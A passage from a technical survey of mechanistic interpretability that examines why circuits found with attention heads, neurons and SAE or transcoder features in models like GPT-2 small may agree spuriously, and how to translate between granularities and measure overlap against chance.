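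Real patching effects are not additive in this way. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of an attribution score into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder. When two features are patched together, the quadratic term includes the product of their changes, which a researcher can't measure by patching them one at a time. Researchers who patch a group of features together can therefore learn something that the block's attribution score did not determine.

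### Shared prompts and corrupted inputs

A unit with the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts has an attribution score of zero, whatever it does in the network. For this reason, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had a nonzero score in the feature experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. In the indirect-object task, the head, neuron and feature circuits will all omit units whose activations don't change, but this agreement is not evidence that those units are unimportant.

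The choice of prompts also affects which units appear. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject) in GPT-2 small. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to their templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts fixed on Google's Gemma-2-2B and changed only the prompts it compared them with. On one task, replacing these comparison prompts with unrelated web text gave a Jaccard index of 0.07 between the old and new sets of feature connections. On a multiple-choice sycophancy task, the search failed completely when the comparison text was not in multiple-choice format.

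In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven analytic choices together on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, taking every setting from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and main layers. The most common claim (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced this to 59%, a larger reduction than from fixing any other single choice.

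If settings alone can move a circuit from early layers to late ones, two teams that copy their settings from the same library may both report late layers because of those settings. Mahale's percentages cover only one model and one task, and they depend on a threshold rule that rejected 78% of combinations for one metric and 0.3% for another. Fixing the prompt variant made less than one percentage point of difference, which seems to conflict with the near-zero overlap between templates in GPT-2 small. But Mahale tried only two prompt variants and scored broad claims about layers and size, which can stay the same when individual edges change.

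The obvious remedy is to repeat both analyses on new templates with a different kind of corruption. If the circuits then differ, the mechanism may still be the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applied a similar check to a protein model, testing whether a circuit found with one corruption worked under the others. The circuits differed in size but shared a core. Researchers comparing granularities can run this test on each description separately, then compare only the parts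 that pass.

### Shared gradients

In the derivation above, the scores of the block, every neuron and every feature all contain the same vector $g$. If $g$ is near zero even though a full patch would change the answer, all these scores will be near zero too. Their agreement is then due to a single failure of the gradient, so it isn't independent evidence that the block is unimportant.

The known errors occur in similar places. Marks and colleagues compared attribution scores with true patching effects for SAE features and error terms, and found that the scores were generally good but sometimes underestimated the effect. The main exceptions were the first MLP block and the residual stream in early layers, which they note is similar to earlier findings on components and neurons. Changing the units does little to fix the problem, because an early activation still has to pass through many nonlinear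 layers.

Some published results depend on each other in this way. Arora and colleagues found their neuron circuits with gradient-based attribution, on the same subject-verb agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used for features. This makes the sizes of the two circuits easier to compare, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence for a shared mechanism.

A researcher can detect this problem by actually patching a random sample of units, including some with scores near zero. Sampling only from the selected units would reveal false positives but not units that the gradient scores wrongly left out. If one description is scored with a different coefficient, such as RelP instead of EAP-IG, the descriptions no longer share a gradient, but they still share prompts and activation differences.

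### Shared selection rules

To get a circuit from a set of scores, researchers must apply a selection rule, such as "keep the ten highest". Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much agreement such a rule can create. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Under a fixed top-ten rule, the two models' selected attention heads overlapped strongly. When they broke ties between equally scored heads at random, the overlap fell sharply. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to a random baseline.

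Tie-breaking can make two analyses appear to agree when they picked out different heads. Suppose a layer has 128 heads, and each analysis gives a positive score to four of them and zero to the rest, with no head scoring positive in both. A rule that keeps the top ten and breaks ties by position in the layer then adds the same six zero-scoring heads to both lists. The lists share 6 of 14 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.43. With random tie-breaking, they would share less than one head on average.

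Ties are less common across granularities, but a shared cut-off has similar effects. If two teams discard every circuit below 80% faithfulness, both will tend to report large circuits, which include components in most layers. Their agreement that the behaviour is "distributed" may then come from the cut-off. Researchers can test for this by comparing the descriptions over a range of cut-offs and breaking ties at random, or by choosing each cut-off on separate data.

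### Shared labels

Agreement on what the units do often depends on automatic labelling, in which a language model reads the texts that activate a unit most and describes what they have in common. If the same model labels a neuron and a feature from the same text collection, any bias in its descriptions affects both. It might label both units "female names" because "Mary" is frequent in the collection, even if one responds to any repeated name and the other to the start of a sentence.

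Several labelling models may agree because they share training data, so their agreement is limited evidence that a label is correct. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a pilot study in which several language models classified the causal claims made in interpretability papers. The models' shared training data included this literature, so the paper treats their agreement as a check on consistency, not as proof of validity. Human judgements on about 25 claims provided a partial reference point. For circuit units, a stronger check is to turn each label into a prediction and test it on new sentences, which requires no labelling model. For example, a unit labelled as detecting repeated names should respond when "Ahmed" occurs twice but not when "Mary" occurs once.

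### Searches confined to earlier findings

Because there are so many features, researchers may be tempted to look for them only where a head analysis has already located the circuit. Statisticians call this kind of problem circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, researchers find no overall change in the firing of a group of neurons, so they split the group by how active each neuron was before the experiment. The less active neurons then seem to have become more active. Random variation alone can produce this, since a neuron that happened to be quiet at first will probably be less quiet later. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical remedies, traces warnings about the practice to the 1940s and reports that it remains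 common.

Suppose a head analysis places the circuit in 3 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and this claim has a probability of 0.40. An unrestricted feature search would find its strongest features in those three layers with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 3/12 = 0.25 if it is false. That result would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 and raise the probability to 0.68. A search confined to the three layers would find its strongest features there whether or not the claim is true, so the probability would stay at 0.40. The confined search could still provide evidence about other questions, such as whether any feature in those layers responds to the repeated name.

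Confined searches can also miss things. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a brain-imaging study of memory, analysed connections across the whole brain, not just between the regions with increased activity. Those regions were almost absent from the networks it found, so a search confined to them would have given very different results.

Prior knowledge can make an argument circular even when the search is unrestricted. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than three thousand studies in that field presented existing knowledge as new discovery over a decade. He recommends building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing the proposed discovery against it. For the indirect-object task, the benchmark could contain the published heads and their roles. A feature circuit would then count as new support only if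 it predicted something the heads alone do not, such as which names make the model fail.

A related error is to count one finding many times. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found that 12% of the papers treated dependent observations as independent, and that another 36% were suspected of doing so. Thirty features of one head's output are dependent in the same way, so if they all respond to the repeated name, they count as one finding about that head.

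### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Sometimes two descriptions even contain the same units under different names. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. The models they studied use gated MLP blocks, in which the activation of neuron $k$ is a product:

$$n_k = \sigma(p_k \cdot x)\,(q_k \cdot x)$$

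Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are learned vectors and $\sigma$ is a function that suppresses negative numbers. When $n_k$ is large and positive, the neuron mainly responds to the direction $q_k + p_k$, and when it is large and negative, to $q_k - p_k$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. A transcoder feature counts as a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, to those of the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gemma 3 4B, the model they studied most closely, has stream vectors of 2,560 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so matches above the threshold are not accidental.

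The analysis covered 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of the active features in the second half of each model, and more than half in 7 of the 13. At a threshold of 0.6, measured two thirds of the way through each model, the share was 38% to 83%. Neuron features are a much smaller share of the full list of features, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. In feature circuits, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%.

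Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, identical except for the random starting point, and counted the features that appeared in both. When the transcoders kept a fixed number of features active per token, 9,800 of 32,000 features recurred, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred and 48% were neuron features. JumpReLU transcoders instead activate each feature above its own learned threshold. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, far more than the transcoder's 13,000 neuron features. Most of the 13 open transcoders are of this type, so the claim that only neuron features are stable doesn't hold in general.

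They then compared the Jacobians of the MLP block and the transcoder. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3, both for all features together and for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the rest. The other features may help the transcoder predict the block's output, but they capture little of how the block responds to small changes in its input.

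The authors state several limits. They studied base models and mostly English text. Most leading open models are now mixture-of-experts models, and the authors' work on these is preliminary. They tested whether derivatives match, but not what happens under intervention. The share of neuron features depends on the threshold and the type of transcoder, and they do not explain the features that recur in JumpReLU transcoders without matching a neuron. They measured interpretability only with automatic methods.

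These results support transcoders in one respect. A transcoder is trained only on the block's input and output, not on the neurons inside, so it could have learned quite different directions. It learns the neurons' own directions, often from two random starting points, which suggests that these directions reflect real structure. The other features may be real too, since some detect particular word pairs that single neurons in Gemma 3 4B do not, though the authors are unsure whether the model itself represents them.

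For a circuit claim, the same match is a reason for caution, because a neuron and its copy are not two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a feature circuit and a neuron circuit agree on the roles of 20 units, and 12 of the features are copies of neurons in the neuron circuit. The agreement on those 12 mainly confirms that the transcoder copied them, which leaves 8 units on which the circuits could have disagreed. In a case study of addition, the features were even chosen using the same output directions and threshold that earlier researchers had used to choose the neurons. In some transcoders, though, the features left after removing the copies are the least likely to reappear after retraining, so the remaining agreement is worth checking with a second transcoder.

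### An audit for shared assumptions

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about networks should list the assumptions behind them and stress-test at least one. When a claim depends on agreement between descriptions, one of those assumptions is that the descriptions are independent. The table gives a test for each way this assumption can fail.

| What the descriptions share | How to detect it | How to remove it |
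|---|---|---|
| A total fixed by arithmetic | Add up the neuron or feature scores, with the error term, and compare the sum with the block's score | Count only agreement on how the total divides among units |
| Prompts and corrupted inputs | Test each circuit on new templates and another corruption | Find each circuit on different prompts |
| Gradients | Patch a random sample of units, including low-scoring ones | Use real patching for one of the descriptions |
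| Selection rule | Vary the cut-off and break ties at random | Choose each cut-off on separate data |
| Automatic labels | Compare the labels with human judgements | Test what each label predicts on new sentences |
| Search area | Check whether one search could have looked outside the other's result | Search the whole network |
| Units that copy each other | Compare the input and output directions of features and neurons | Leave out the copies and recompute the agreement |

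## Translating between heads, neurons and features

A circuit of heads might list head 5.5 (head 5 of layer 5), and a circuit of features might list feature 7,515 of the same layer. A researcher can't tell from these names whether the two take part in the same step. To compare the circuits, the researcher has to describe both in the same terms, such as one kind of unit, a set of roles, or the variables of an algorithm. Every such translation discards some detail, so two circuits that differ only in that detail will seem to agree.

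### From features to heads

A feature of an attention layer does not come with a head attached. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, get around this by training the SAE on an earlier vector. Before head $k$ applies its output matrix $W_O$, it holds a weighted average $z_k$, which has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. Joining these vectors for the 12 heads of a layer gives 768 numbers, and one SAE per layer learns to rebuild the joined vector. The output direction $d_i$ of feature $i$ then divides into 12 slices, one per head, and the share of head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the sum of all the lengths:

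$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a layer has three heads with slices of length 0.8, 0.6 and 0, their shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. Kissane and colleagues call this weight-based head attribution. It needs no prompts, and sorting the features by one head's share also shows what that head mainly writes.

"Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders" examined the top ten features of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and found only 14 heads whose ten features were all closely related. The other heads, about 90%, therefore seem to do more than one job. Head 10.2, for example, had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. To check this without a sparse autoencoder, the researchers wrote synthetic texts of both kinds and ablated each head in layer 10. Ablating 10.2 hurt the model's performance most on both kinds of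 text.

The method can also distinguish heads that look alike. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Layer 5 has two such heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and the features suggested that 5.1 responds only to matches of at least two tokens. When Kissane and colleagues shortened longer matches to one token, 5.1's attention to the predicted position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. In the indirect-object prompts, the repeated name usually creates a one-token match, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' circuit including 5.5 but not 5.1.

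The shares leave out $W_O$, so a long slice may add little to the residual stream, and two heads' slices may partly cancel there. The shares are also the same for every prompt. For a single prompt, Kissane and colleagues use the encoder instead. Before the nonlinear function, and ignoring constants, a feature's activation is a sum of one term per head, $\sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k$, where $w_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s slice of the feature's encoder weights. The lists of top features are even rougher than the shares, and can be a poor guide to what a head does in one task. The list for head 7.9 consists of phrases that give reasons, such as "because" and "for which", although in the indirect-object task this head steers attention away from the repeated name.

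### From features to neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski identified neuron features by comparing the input and output directions of a transcoder feature and a neuron, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A neuron and an SAE feature have to match in both their input and output directions. Similar input directions show only that the two respond to similar activations, and similar output directions show only that they change the residual stream in similar directions. An SAE trained on an MLP block's output reads that output, while the block's neurons read its input, so only the SAE's output directions are directly comparable with a neuron's.

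Matching each feature to a single neuron misses features that the network spreads over several neurons. If a feature's output direction is an equal mixture of $k$ perpendicular neuron directions, its cosine similarity with each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$. This is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.58 for three, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 exclude equal mixtures of three or more. If mixtures can include any number of neurons, every feature will normally match, because a layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons writing to a 768-dimensional stream, which is normally enough to rebuild any direction exactly. The researcher therefore has to limit the number of neurons and report how much of the feature they recover. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lack of any guaranteed sparse correspondence between neurons and features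 as a reason for replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders.

The alternative is to correlate activations. The researcher runs both units on the same tokens and computes

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(f_i, n_k)}{\sigma(f_i)\,\sigma(n_k)}$$

where $f_i$ and $n_k$ are the activations of the feature and the neuron, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This works even when the directions are not comparable. But two units that fire on the same word and write in perpendicular directions have a correlation near 1, although they do different things to the stream.

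Correlations for matching should also come from a large and varied body of text, because on a narrow set of prompts many units can correlate strongly just by responding to the same word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives an example from the indirect-object task. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. One feature, labelled as detecting cryptographic keys, was on average about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Removing it did not restore the right answers, and accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. Nine other features separated failures from successes almost as well.

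### From fine units to their parent component

Each neuron belongs to one MLP block, so assigning it to a block is exact. Transcoder features and features of a block's output also belong to one block each. A feature of the residual stream doesn't belong to any single block, because the stream adds together the outputs of all earlier blocks.

Comparing neuron circuits first requires checking what "neuron" means. In the software library CircuitKIT (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*), an MLP neuron is by default one coordinate of the residual stream at the block's input or output. A setting switches to the block's hidden coordinates. In GPT-2 small, the default gives 768 neurons per block and the other setting gives 3,072. The two numberings are unrelated, so circuits found under different settings can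 be compared by block but not by neuron number. For attention, a "neuron" is one channel of a head.

The researcher must then combine the units' scores into one score for the parent. This applies to both earlier examples, the block with feature scores of +3.0, −2.8 and +0.1 and the block with thirty features at +0.1 each.

| Pooling rule | Block with three features | Block with thirty features |
|---|---|---|
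| Signed sum | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Largest single score | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The rules rank the blocks differently. The signed sum, with the error term included, simply reproduces the block's own score. The other two rules can differ from the component analysis, but they measure how strong the units are, not the block's overall effect on the answer. Pooling also discards which units were active, and a researcher can't recover that information from the component.

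### Grouping units by role

Units of different kinds can be compared if they have the same function. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their indirect-object circuit into seven classes. The table gives the role of each class on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
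| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
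| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Write names when the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's contribution to one chosen later unit and holds the other heads fixed to measure its direct effect. Path patching identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the main direct causes of the right answer. To test whether these heads copy names, they passed a name's stream vector through each head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ and then through the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

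The table contains no neurons because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks while tracing the circuit. In a preliminary check, GPT-2 small still did the task well after they removed any single MLP block other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the later blocks together. The head circuit therefore omits part of the mechanism, and translating the heads cannot recover it.

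It is easy to match roles too generously. Ge and colleagues traced a circuit of SAE and transcoder features through all of GPT-2 small for one prompt and a variant with the first two names swapped. They report strong consistency with Wang and colleagues' head circuit because they found groups of features corresponding to its name mover, S-inhibition, induction and previous-token heads. They name ten heads for these groups, and seven are in the corresponding classes above. The other three (3.2, 4.1 and 7.6) are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Some difference is unsurprising, since Ge and colleagues analysed individual prompts and Wang and colleagues averaged over many. But the evidence for close agreement is much stronger for the roles than for the heads.

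Heads with the same role name can also do different jobs. Induction heads normally help to predict the word that followed the current word's previous occurrence, which would be "went" in the example. In the indirect-object circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". The label "induction" accurately describes how these heads attend, but it gives little information about what the circuit uses them for.

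### Matching units to a causal variable

A stricter translation matches each unit to a variable in an explicit algorithm. Suppose an algorithm $A$ computes its output through an intermediate variable $V$, and a researcher claims that the activation $h$ in the network $N$ holds this variable. An interchange intervention is activation patching with a matching swap in the algorithm. The researcher patches $h$ from a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$, and does the same with $V$. The claim predicts that the two outputs match:

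$$N\big(b;\ h \leftarrow h(s)\big) = A\big(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

If this holds for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the proposed matching. If the algorithm has several variables, it must also pass when the researcher swaps any combination of them, taking each variable's value from its own source input. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

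For example, a network adds three numbers, and the claim is that $h$ holds the sum of the first two. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12 after the source value of $h$ replaces the base value. If $h$ held only the first number, the network would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Without the swap, both algorithms give 6, so accuracy on ordinary inputs can't distinguish them.

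Wang and colleagues ran an interchange intervention on the four S-inhibition heads, although they did not call it that. To separate the token signal (the repeated name itself) from the position signal (its place in the sentence), they changed the name, its place or both in the source sentences.

The table gives the average logit difference (the indirect object's logit minus the subject's) after patching in the heads' outputs from six kinds of source.

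| Repeated name in the source | Same place as in the base | Opposite place |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Moving the name reverses the model's preference in every row, so the position signal matters more. But the figures also fall from row to row, which a pure position signal can't explain. Wang and colleagues fit the results with $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$, where $P$ is 1 for the same place and −1 for the opposite one, and $T$ is 1 for the same name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. An algorithm therefore needs two variables to describe what these heads pass on.

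This method works at every granularity, because a researcher can use the same pairs of inputs to swap a head's output, a group of neurons or a single feature. If all of them pass the test, they carry the same variable. The translation does not preserve how the units compute that variable. The method also requires the researcher to think of the right variable beforehand, and "place in the sentence" turned out to be too vague.

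### What the attention features confirmed and added

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. They had patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance, and the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 against 3.56). That ruled out absolute position, but in the example the signal could still have encoded that "John" is the second name, that it follows "and", or how many tokens come between it and its repetition.

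Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in the attention features of layer 5 at the second occurrence of the name. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed one at a time. All three fire on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". Two matter when the subject comes first (as John does in "John and Mary") and appear to represent that the token occurred earlier, before "and". The third matters when the subject comes second and appears to represent that the earlier occurrence followed "and". Path patching through the S-inhibition heads identified the same three features, which confirms the route the head analysis had proposed. Features in layers 3 and 6 showed a similar pattern.

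They then tested the new hypothesis without the SAE. They patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences, and measured how much of the logit difference remained relative to setting these outputs to zero.

| Change in the source sentence | Logit difference retained |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text before the sentence and extra text between the two occurrences | 93% |
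| "and" becomes "alongside" | 43% |

Replacing "and" with "alongside" weakened the effect much more than three large changes that kept the name on the same side of "and". An unusual word like "alongside" might disturb the model in some other way, but five other replacements, including "with", "plus" and a comma, also left only 29% to 68% of the effect. These results are strong evidence against explaining the effect by distance or by a simple count of names. They do not show that "and" is the whole signal, because every replacement left some of the effect.

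The feature analysis also led to a more accurate description of the S-inhibition heads. To examine how head 8.6 influences name mover 9.9, Kissane and colleagues split the attention score for the second name into contributions from pairs of features. When the second name is the subject, these pairs reduce attention to it, as the label "S-inhibition" suggests. When the second name is the indirect object, they increase attention to it, so the head partly promotes the right name instead of suppressing the wrong one.

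Ge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different SAEs. The same heads take part in both name orders, but they found that the features are completely different. When "John" comes first, the last token retrieves the name after "and". When "Mary" comes first, repeated mentions of "John" suppress that route, and the model retrieves a feature for the sentence's likely main topic. They warn that their analysis of particular inputs may not generalise. The two studies agree on the role of "and", and both found a difference between the two orders that averaging over them hides.

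### How independent the feature search was

The feature search by Kissane and colleagues depended on the head circuit. They chose layers 5 and 6 because the known induction heads are there, and they looked at the repeated name because Wang and colleagues had traced the signal to that position. Finding the features in layer 5 at that token therefore adds no evidence about location. The result does provide new evidence about the signal's content, because the search could have found features for distance, as Wang and colleagues had guessed, or for the first and second name. The follow-up experiment without an SAE could also have failed. This new evidence contradicted the earlier account of the signal's content.

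Some of the agreement came from text outside the task. Kissane and colleagues inspected late-layer features on ordinary text and found many that predict a name mentioned earlier. Using the weights, they attributed these features mainly to heads 9.6 and 9.9, both name movers, and attributed features that suppress a repeated token to 10.7, a negative name mover. They knew the published classes when they labelled the features, but the SAE was trained without them, and the features could have come from other heads. Ge and colleagues traced their circuit from the output through every layer, so they could also have found different components, though they too named their groups after the published classes.

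### What drops out in translation

In this task, translating heads into features loses more information about attention patterns than about anything else. An SAE on attention outputs describes what the heads write, but not why they attended where they did. Ge and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed and replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, which makes the effect of one active feature on the next exactly linear. The resulting graph shows "Mary" being copied from its position to the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads direct attention to it, because they act by changing the name movers' attention weights. Ge and colleagues recover this step by separately tracing the important attention scores as products of pairs of features. Without this second analysis, a feature circuit can agree perfectly with the head circuit on what the name movers copy and still omit how the model chooses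 the name.

Error terms drop out when researchers keep only interpretable units. Ge and colleagues remove them from the circuit. Kissane and colleagues found that the layer 5 error term had little effect on the task, and that their SAEs for layers 1 to 6 kept the logit difference close to normal. The SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 were too inaccurate, so the team could not build a feature circuit for the whole task. Only 7 of the 26 heads are in the layers with adequate SAEs. All the S-inhibition heads and name movers are outside them, so the features could not give a full account of what those heads write. A researcher can still divide the error among the heads, because the joined vector splits exactly:

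$$z_k = \sum_i f_i\, d_{i,k} + b_k + \varepsilon_k$$

A large $\varepsilon_k$ means the translation leaves much of head $k$'s output unexplained, even if the identified features match the head's published role.

Features that extend over several layers have no single parent. The "and" features of layers 3, 5 and 6 might be three units or one variable that three layers help to write, and training SAEs on one layer at a time can't show which. Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once, let one feature have an output direction in each layer. Researchers could divide such a feature among the layers by the lengths of these directions, as with heads, but the head circuit would then seem to match several separate features even though the crosscoder found only one.

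## Measuring overlap and correcting for chance

After putting two circuits into the same units, a researcher can count how many units they share. To interpret that count, the researcher needs to know how much unrelated circuits would overlap by chance, and the highest overlap the two methods could reach, given that each may return a somewhat different circuit every time it runs.

### Jaccard index, kappa and rank correlation

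The Jaccard index divides the number of shared units by the number in either circuit:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 26 heads that share 15 contain 37 different heads between them, so their Jaccard index is $J$ = 15/37 = 0.41. The index ignores the units that both circuits leave out, which is useful when circuits are small, but it is lower when the circuits differ in size. If a 10-head circuit lies wholly inside a 50-head circuit, the index is only 0.20, while containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger, is 1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both measures for circuits found with different random seeds. On the indirect-object task, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 and the median containment 0.93, so the circuits were mostly nested. Containment is easy to inflate, though, because a circuit of all 144 heads contains every other circuit.

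Cohen's kappa treats the two methods as judges who decide, for every unit on one list, whether it belongs to the circuit:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In the example they agree on the 15 shared heads and the 107 heads that neither includes, so $p_o$ = 122/144 = 0.85. This looks high only because both methods leave out most heads. By chance they would agree on $(26/144)^2 + (118/144)^2$ = 0.70 of them, so kappa is 0.48. When both circuits have $k$ of the model's $N$ units and share $s$, the formula simplifies to

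$$\kappa = \frac{s - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Since $k^2/N$ is the overlap expected by chance, kappa is the share of the possible overlap beyond chance that the circuits achieve.

Rank correlation suits methods that score every unit and don't draw a boundary. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of unit $i$, and there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

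Spearman's $\rho$ gives every rank equal weight, which is a problem when only a few units matter. Suppose two methods rank GPT-2 small's 144 heads identically, except that the second swaps the first's top ten with the next ten, keeping the order within each group. Then $\rho$ is 0.996, although the two top tens share no heads. Now suppose both methods put the same 26 heads first but order the heads randomly within the 26 and within the other 118. If the circuit is the top 26 heads, the two methods find the same circuit, yet $\rho$ is only about 0.44. Rank-biased overlap partly avoids these problems by comparing the two lists at every depth and giving the top more weight.

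### How much overlap chance produces

If two methods each pick $k$ of $N$ units at random, each unit in the first set has probability $k/N$ of being in the second. The two sets therefore share $k^2/N$ units on average, and their Jaccard index is near $k/(2N-k)$. The table applies these formulas to 26 heads, the size of the published indirect-object circuit, and to 369 neurons, or 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 small.

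| | Heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 144 | 36,864 |
| Units in each circuit | 26 | 369 |
| Units shared by chance | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Jaccard index by chance | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Jaccard index if they share nine units | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| Probability of sharing nine or more by chance | 2% | 1% |

A Jaccard index of 0.012 between the neuron circuits is slightly stronger evidence against chance than 0.21 between the head circuits, so raw values from different granularities aren't comparable.

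Translating neuron sets into coarser units can make unrelated sets appear to overlap. Two random sets of 100 neurons, spread over 12 equal MLP blocks, share 0.27 neurons on average, with a Jaccard index near 0.001. The probability that one set misses a given block is $(11/12)^{100}$, or about 0.02%, so each set touches all 12 blocks about 99.8% of the time. If a researcher translates both sets into "blocks that contain a selected neuron", the Jaccard index will almost always be 1. Researchers can correct for this by translating random neuron sets in the same way and using their overlap as the baseline. Here the baseline would be about 1, so the comparison couldn't provide any evidence. Comparing the number of selected neurons per block, or their total score, would be more informative.

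A uniform baseline can also underestimate the overlap expected by chance. If both methods tend to pick heads from the last six layers, the random circuits should be drawn from those 72 heads, not all 144. Two random circuits of 26 heads then share 9.4 heads on average, with a Jaccard index of about 0.22. To show that two methods found the same heads, and not just the same layers, a study should use random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the real circuits.

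Some researchers report overlap as a multiple of chance. Mahale found a mean Jaccard index of 0.14 between circuits for the indirect-object task, about 45 times the 0.003 expected for two random circuits of a typical size, 200 edges. He adds that beating chance "at this scale is not evidence of much" because the chance level is so low. The multiple can also rank results in the wrong order. In *Circuit Condensation*, the circuits for completing docstrings had a Jaccard index of 0.76, or 45 times chance, while those for the indirect-object task had 0.53, or 205 times chance. The docstring circuits agree more closely but have a lower multiple because their chance level was higher.

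### What ties did to the overlap between heads

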